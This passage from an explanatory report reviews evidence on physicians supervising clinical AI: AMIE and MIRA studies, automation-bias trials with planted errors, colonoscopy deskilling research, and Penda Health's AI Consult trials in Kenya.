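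In the Boston study, a physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen, so the study did not test asynchronous oversight. Every patient was also due to see another clinician. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses, worded as matters to discuss with their doctor. It therefore had more freedom than g-AMIE but much closer supervision.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though with 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. But the preprint describes three times a supervisor stepped in with a comment, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification in that version.

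AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Raters who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between its plans and the clinicians' in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had the advantage of the patient's record, a physical examination when the visit was in person, and usually AMIE's transcript.

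Several details from Boston bear on whether g-AMIE's design would work:

- Clinicians returned surveys on 60 visits, and in 16 of them they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so better software should help. In Boston the clinician still saw the patient. With asynchronous oversight, approving a case unread would leave it with no check at all.
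- Two people had to leave the study when the chat revealed that they really wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. Their records gave other reasons for the visit. AMIE's questions uncovered the real concern, but a clinic can't rely on the booking form to decide which patients are suitable for an AI interview.
- One clinician thought the chat had been somewhat harmful, because AMIE's mention of lymphoma, a cancer, might have made the patient anxious, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. This supports g-AMIE's rule that a physician should see a diagnosis before the patient does.

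The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and they had to speak English and own a computer. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE recognises them.

Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases. In interviews they said it let them spend the visit checking the history and discussing treatment instead of collecting basic facts. When the AI is used before a visit rather than in place of one, the physician can still look at the patient and ask about anything the software missed. This may save much less time than replacing the visit, and the study did not measure time saved.

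A larger trial should provide better evidence. Schaekermann and Chen's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (2026) announces a comparison of Google's AI with standard practice, using real patients at Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as under way.

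### How many consultations one physician can supervise

Google's case for these systems rests on the shortage of clinicians. *AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026) cites a World Health Organization forecast of a worldwide shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. It proposes "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients under a physician's authority so that she can care for more people. That works only if supervising a consultation takes her much less time than holding one.

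Live supervision fails this test, since in Boston one physician had to watch each chat and another clinician had to see the patient. The French company Alan supervises its chatbot, Mo, more loosely: a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues argue that such schemes can serve only as many patients as there are clinicians available at the time, whereas asynchronous review can wait until a physician is free.

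In the g-AMIE study, reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study. Typing is probably slower than talking, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller. The physician must also hold a full consultation with any patient whose case she can't settle from g-AMIE's note. If a review takes 60% as long as a consultation, and a share *f* of patients also need a consultation, each case takes on average 0.6 + *f* times as long as a consultation.

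| Patients who also need a consultation | Physician time per case | Patients handled in the time of 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 167 |
| 6.7%, the share of g-AMIE messages not sent in the test | 67% | 150 |
| 20% | 80% | 125 |
| 40% | 100% | 100 |

On these figures, one physician could look after about 50% more patients. That would be valuable where waiting lists are long, but it is far from one physician supervising hundreds of AI consultations a day. The gain could disappear if real patients are more complicated than actors, or if physicians are more cautious when the risk is real.

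Better software could shorten the reviews. g-AMIE's long notes took more time to check than the clinicians' notes, and the physicians asked for bullet points in place of dense paragraphs. But a company can also increase the number of reviews each physician does by allowing less time for each one. Suppose an ordinary consultation takes 20 minutes, so that a careful review takes 12. A physician could then do 40 reviews in an eight-hour day without a break. If her employer expects 100, she has less than five minutes for each transcript, note and message. The physicians in the test found editing mentally demanding even though they did not have to do it all day.

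To go much further, physicians would have to stop reviewing every case. The plans for Utah's prescribing pilots include a move to reviewing only a sample, and Brodeur and colleagues expect future studies to show which cases an AI could manage without individual approval. That would be delegation, at A3, and would need its own evidence. If the software handled sore throats on its own, the physician's queue would contain mostly difficult cases, which take longer than average to review.

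Neither AMIE study tested how the quality of review changes as the queue grows, so there is no sound basis yet for a fixed ratio. An employer could test this by slipping cases with known errors into the queue and recording how many the physicians catch at 20, 40 and 60 reviews a day. It could then set the daily limit below the point where the catch rate starts to fall, and test again whenever the software changes.

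Under g-AMIE's design, the reviewing physician "retains accountability" for each decision, but an employed physician may have little control over how many she must make. If the company sets a quota of 100 transcripts a day and she misses a bleeding ulcer in the eighty-third, much of the responsibility is the company's under the argument that liability should follow control. Paying her for each message she approves would make matters worse, because she would lose money by taking the time to phone a patient.

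## Tests of clinicians who review AI advice

A physician who reviews an AI's work makes patients safer only if she rejects its mistakes and accepts its correct answers. Most rules for clinical AI are based on the assumption that she can do both. Researchers have tested this assumption by planting errors in AI advice and measuring how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

### Trials with planted errors

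*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

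| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points on the reasoning score. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used it. Participants had more than 12 minutes per case, over twice as long as a physician who must approve 100 transcripts in a day would have for each.

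The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. It was also small. The published results cover 44 participants, although the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify*, gives an enrolment of 50. The flawed advice was wrong half the time, an error rate no hospital would accept in software it bought. A physician who spotted one planted error may have become suspicious of the rest of the advice, so errors from a normally reliable system could be harder to catch.

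*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience helps clinicians review AI advice, though less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

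| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias also affects real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which ECG machines wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. These clinicians did much better than the radiologists, possibly because a clinician can check the machine's reading against the ECG trace in a few seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

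According to the same review, showing clinicians the software's reasons does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A warning about the particular case may work better. In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three AI models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

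This is encouraging, but the warning came from other AI models, so it depends on them not sharing ChatGPT's mistakes. It also raises a question about the physician's role, because if three models can identify a doubtful recommendation, the software could use their ratings to withhold it or try again before she sees anything.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together

Clinicians who use AI can do better than clinicians without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians using AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone, and some did worse.

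A study that compares physicians with and without AI, but never tests the software alone, gives little evidence about whether the clinician should be involved. Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of cases correctly alone and 77% with AI. The team is the most accurate arrangement if the software alone gets 74%, but if the software alone gets 85%, the physicians have lowered its accuracy by eight points. The study would report the same seven-point gain in both situations.

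Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose cases with or without a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and also tested the model alone. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, and the model alone scored higher than either group. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article by Emanuel and colleagues, gives a median score of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for physicians using it. Later trials have found somewhat better results for physicians using AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes a modest improvement from GPT-4 in a trial that gave physicians the information in stages, as in a real case.

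Emanuel and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, from medicine and elsewhere, which suggests that working together improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. A person who is less accurate than the model can still help if she knows which cases it gets wrong, but people are often poor judges of that. The physicians in the planted-error trials trusted bad advice, while epocrates reports that people were averse to algorithmic advice in 75% of studies, with experts the most averse.

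In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development re-analyse the evidence behind this meta-analysis and dispute the pessimistic reading. They argue that the original experimenters paid too little attention to whether people could learn. The objection is reasonable, because somebody new to a system can't know where it fails. But learning requires feedback, and a physician who approves a message to a patient may never hear what happened to him, for example if he goes to another hospital.

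There is also evidence that people and AI can make up for each other's weaknesses. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a Max Planck study in which combined groups did best because people and AI made systematically different errors. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* reports that physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. Both studies are evidence for combining judgements, but reviewing is slightly different, because a physician who has already read the AI's diagnosis no longer has an independent opinion to combine with it.

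### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

AI systems are improving at the work that clinicians are supposed to check. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians overall on real emergency cases, using only the health records available at the time.

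*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an AI system that handles treatment as well as diagnosis. MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record. It questions a patient by chat, requests examination findings, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs, and arranges surgery or admission. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real US hospital records, and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A second AI program played each patient and answered only from the recorded history.

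MIRA and two groups of physicians worked through the same 311 cases with the same tools.

| | Diagnosed correctly | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% | 273 |
| Four board-certified physicians | 78.1% | 243 |
| Four residents and two board-certified physicians | 71.1% | 221 |

MIRA also followed treatment guidelines more often. In a separate test of 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), a modified version recommended admission for all 38 patients who needed it and nine of the 42 who did not.

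Part of the difference in diagnosis may come from how much information MIRA and the physicians gathered. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had originally done, while the board-certified physicians ordered 28%, though the physicians requested slightly more imaging. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the extra blood tests could themselves explain MIRA's higher accuracy (Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026)). This does not make the result unfair, because ordering the right tests is part of a physician's job. But physicians have less reason to be thorough when ordering tests for a simulated patient than they would at work.

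The cases were also more clear-cut than those in an emergency department. In the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a referee of an earlier version objected that the researchers had removed patients with an ambiguous diagnosis, and that the task suited an AI better than a human. The comparison in that version included only the mixed group of six, which the referees thought too junior. Ferber and colleagues note that MIRA's underlying models might have been trained on the MIMIC-IV records, although access to the database requires registration.

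However, The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, which newer models have since surpassed. Current software could therefore probably do better than 87.8% on these cases.

MIRA was wrong in about 38 of the 311 cases. The researchers did not ask physicians to review its diagnoses, so nobody knows whether supervision would have helped. That depends on how many of the 38 errors a reviewer would have corrected and how many of the 273 correct diagnoses the reviewer would have changed.

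### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose software assesses 1,000 patients and a clinician reviews every case, correcting 60% of the software's errors and overturning 2% of its correct outputs. The net effect of her review depends heavily on how often the software is wrong.

| | Software wrong in 5% of cases | Software wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 30 | 6 |
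| Errors she misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 24 |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns, but in the second she has only ten errors to find and 990 correct outputs that she might wrongly change.

To find where review stops helping, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, or equivalently when *e* is greater than *o* / (*c* + *o*). In this example the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. MIRA's error rate is about 12%, so this reviewer would cut its 38 errors to about 21.

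The example makes several assumptions that could change the answer:

- It counts all errors as equally harmful. At the 1% error rate, the clinician corrects six errors and introduces about 20, so review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects would have done more than 3.3 times as much harm on average. That is plausible if she catches missed bleeding ulcers and her own mistakes are mostly unnecessary blood tests.
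- It assumes she is equally alert at both error rates. If she became less careful because errors were rare, and caught only 30% of them, about 27 errors would remain in the second column.
- It assumes that she reviews everything. Suppose the software could identify its 100 least certain cases, and these contained eight of the ten errors. If she reviewed only those 100, about seven errors would remain in total, fewer than with full review or with none.
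- It assumes that she can overturn an output alone. If a second clinician had to agree, and this reduced wrongful changes from 2% to 0.5% without blocking any good corrections, about nine errors would remain.

The 60% and 2% figures are invented, and real reviewers may be worse. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the right rating 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a wrong rating 17.7% of the time when it was right. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong in more than 28% of cases. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most clinical work, because choosing a neighbouring BI-RADS category does not always affect the patient's care. But the physicians who edited g-AMIE's cases also worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

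A hospital therefore needs to measure how well its clinicians review AI advice and how accurate its software is. It needs to repeat both measurements, because a software update could bring the error rate below the break-even point, and clinicians who rely on the software may become worse at correcting it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

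Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after (results reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion*). Experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. If the software caused the whole drop, it led endoscopists to find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

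The study can't establish that the software was the cause, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigning some endoscopists to use AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups. A heavier workload could also have made endoscopists less careful.

Even if the software was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. An endoscopist who is used to seeing boxes on the screen might search less actively without them but still be able to recognise an adenoma. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had detection software. Such a habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

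### Later evidence from Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

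| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The researchers suggest that the Polish endoscopists' decline may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when their unassisted results fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it.

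Most hospitals that buy detection software will be in the same situation as the Polish ones. They do not plan to remove it, so their endoscopists will work without it only occasionally, perhaps because it has crashed or they are covering a shift at another clinic. Even if an endoscopist's performance would recover after the hospital gave up AI altogether, that would not help a patient examined on one of those days.

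The Norwegian results are also consistent with a real decline. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some inexperienced endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14. The two studies also differ in that one counted polyps of 5 mm and the other counted adenomas, and not every polyp of that size is an adenoma.

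Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline over three years of AI use. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before. But people also gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies justify checking clinicians' unassisted performance regularly, but they do not show that AI generally makes clinicians worse.

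### Trainees who never learn the skill

A trainee who has always worked with AI might never acquire the skill that experienced endoscopists had before the software was introduced. She might later have to supervise software whose mistakes she can't recognise. A before-and-after study would not detect this problem, because she has no earlier performance without AI to compare.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education* explains how this could happen. A trainee in emergency medicine must learn to list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, put the most dangerous ones first and change her mind as results arrive. If she asks a chatbot for the answer before trying, she gets less practice at these skills. The concern is plausible, but much of the support for it comes from opinion articles and surveys. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which reports on a pilot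 exercise for second-year medical students, also describes the evidence on automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

The colonoscopy evidence on trainees is mildly reassuring. The inexperienced Norwegians found more polyps with the software, and their later results were no worse than their first ones. But by the last phase, an average of almost two years had passed since their first colonoscopy in the study, so they might have been expected to improve with experience even without AI. The researchers had predicted that the software's benefit would last after its removal, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no sign that it did.

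Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported a more positive result from Poland in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Endoscopists who had used AI in their initial training later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

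In these colonoscopy studies, the software points at something and the trainee can look at it at once, which is good feedback for learning a visual skill. The results may not carry over to a chatbot that provides a finished diagnosis, because it gives the trainee much less to practise on. A cautious teaching hospital could require trainees to write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and assess them regularly without the AI.

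### The case against relying on the clinician

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators depend too much on individual clinicians to catch AI errors. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he thinks most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise for this. His example is software that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital instead of signs of disease. Somebody comparing results from several hospitals could discover that, but a physician looking at one X-ray would be unlikely to.

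Where clinicians must review AI now, Price proposes that regulators and hospitals give them clear, limited tasks, training, and continuing support. In the longer term, the FDA and other bodies would test whether a system works with minimal supervision, including in places with little medical expertise, and experts would then audit random samples of its output. The eye test IDx-DR already fits much of this description.

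*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could face a claim for delayed treatment if the AI turns out to be right.

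The reviewing clinician's incentives make her a less useful check. Disagreeing with the AI takes more work than clicking to agree, and it carries legal risk, so she will probably let through some errors she has noticed. The AMA's proposed protection for physicians who reject AI advice would reduce this pressure but would not help with errors she doesn't notice.

Emanuel and colleagues go further than either of these critics. They think AI alone will probably soon provide better care than physicians, or than AI under physicians' control, in five kinds of cognitive work: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing long-term illness. They expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Nearly all their evidence comes from written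 cases and simulations, as epocrates points out. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care, as one runs an AI clinic company and the other has invested in it.

### The case for keeping the clinician

Many researchers who build or assess these systems still want physicians to supervise them. Jakob Kather, whose group helped to develop MIRA, compared it to an autopilot and said that physicians would always have ultimate responsibility. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast imaging specialist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that clinicians should keep oversight, communication with patients and final decisions, because no one has yet shown that MIRA or AMIE is safe with real patients. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight.

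Miranda Gómez's argument is strong for new systems. MIRA's accuracy on eight conditions is weak evidence of how it would handle a patient with two illnesses at once, or one whose illness is not among the eight. Unfamiliar cases are likely to raise the error rate, and a hospital that doesn't know the rate can't know that it is below the break-even point. The argument weakens as evidence from real patients accumulates, so it supports supervision for a period, but not necessarily permanently.

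Defenders also propose remedies for the failures in the trials. More training seems the least promising, since the physicians in Pakistan had already received 20 hours of it. The traffic-light warnings did better. The Max Planck re-analysis implies that telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out should help them learn when to trust the software. Hospitals could also ask clinicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and send disagreements to a third person. This preserves the independence that made mixed groups accurate, but it saves little time because clinicians still do nearly all of their original work.

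Price's audits are cheap and can reveal a fault that affects many patients, but they usually find an error after it has reached the patient. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but before relying on audits for a blood thinner, the hospital or the state would need good evidence that the software was more accurate without a reviewer than with one.

Utah's pilot could provide some of that evidence. While physicians still approve every Doctronic renewal, an independent panel could judge the cases in which they disagreed with the software, without knowing which side recommended what. The panel would also need a sample of the cases in which the physicians and the software agreed, to find errors that both missed. The state could then estimate how many bad renewals and how many good ones the physicians block, before deciding whether to let the software prescribe without them.

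## An AI that checks clinicians in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has reversed the usual arrangement in which clinicians review an AI's work. The clinician assesses the patient and chooses a treatment, and software called AI Consult checks the notes for mistakes while the patient is still there. This is A1, advisory decision support, on Liu and Liu's scale because the software can't order or prescribe anything.

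Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers. They train for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe independently for patients of all ages.

### What happens during a visit

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the visit of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen displayed an instruction to check his heart, because his pulse was fast. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

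*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system produces such a warning. The record system has five key fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the drugs. Each time the clinician types in one and moves on, the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good warnings. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

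- Green means no concern. A tick appears and the clinician carries on.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and she can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A message covers the screen, and she must read and acknowledge it before she can continue. She can then change her plan, which triggers a new check, or leave it as it was.

The clinician has the final word at every level, including red.

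Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red warnings for missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature. Hospitals make the same decisions about timing and thresholds for sepsis alerts.

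### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In total, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those 49, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded its warnings without showing them to anyone treating the patient. Korom and colleagues report comparing 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

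A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians who had the tool, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First month | Main period, from 1 March |
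|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that in the main period the tool cut diagnostic errors from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. Even with the tool, the panel found errors in about half of the treatment plans. But when two of the panel's raters read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

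OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters, and helped to analyse and report the results. Several co-authors work at OpenAI. Penda, which built the tool around OpenAI's model, also had a reason to want good results. These interests are unlikely to have produced the whole difference, because assignment was random and the raters didn't know which group they were rating.

### What encouragement added

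The tool made little difference to treatment in the first month because clinicians often did not act on its warnings. At the start of the rollout, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it.

Penda's managers then began to promote the tool. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, training sessions covered real cases in which a warning had helped, and each clinician learned how her rate of unresolved red warnings compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

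Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with much of the improvement, and it probably did help. But during the first month Penda also made the software faster and rewrote its instructions to cut unhelpful warnings. Nobody assigned the campaign to some clinics and not others, so the study can't separate the campaign's effect from that of the better software.

### The 2026 trial

A larger test of patients' health followed almost at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult 2.0. The paper describes this tool as almost identical to the one in the 2025 study. It used GPT-4o and the same three colours, but this time nobody added incentives to use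 it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. The paper's authors include Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

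| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the software. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew on the clinics in very different proportions, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort a simple comparison. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. WEMU reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the number of failures did not fall.

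The officers' decisions did look better with the software. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

### How fewer errors can leave patients no better off

Suppose a clinical officer prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, a red warning appears, and she cancels the prescription. A physician who rates the notes will count one fewer error, but the patient would have recovered either way. The harm from an unnecessary antibiotic is mostly a small contribution to drug resistance, which a phone call two weeks later can't detect.

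Even errors that matter rarely lead to a treatment failure. If the 2025 results held, the software would prevent about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. The 2026 trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 to 10. For a drop that large, about one in seven of the prevented errors would have had to be serious enough to cause a failure. If only one in twenty were, the software would prevent three or four failures per 1,000, and the trial would probably miss the difference. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

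Some of the improvement may also come only from fuller notes. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool were writing a median of 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. An officer who always asks about allergies but never records the answer will score better once a warning prompts her to type it, even though her patients get the same care.

The trial gives little reason to expect other benefits to appear years later. Treating high blood pressure can bring such delayed benefits, but officers with the software were no more likely to diagnose it or start treating it.

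Patients' own reports are a poor guide too. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said on a follow-up call that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they came for.

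Finally, a warning can't help if the officer doesn't act on it. In the trial, a panel judged the advice given with 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Some officers in the group without the software had probably used it before, since the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller than the software's real effect.

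The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model costs about four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, preventing each failure costs about $8 in model charges, plus the cost of installing and maintaining the software. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the software, although prescribing for patients with fever did not measurably change.

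### The clinician's part where physicians are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to Agweyu and colleagues, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A Kenyan clinical officer with a difficult case often has no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult can be useful without matching a physician, because the realistic alternative is an officer working alone.

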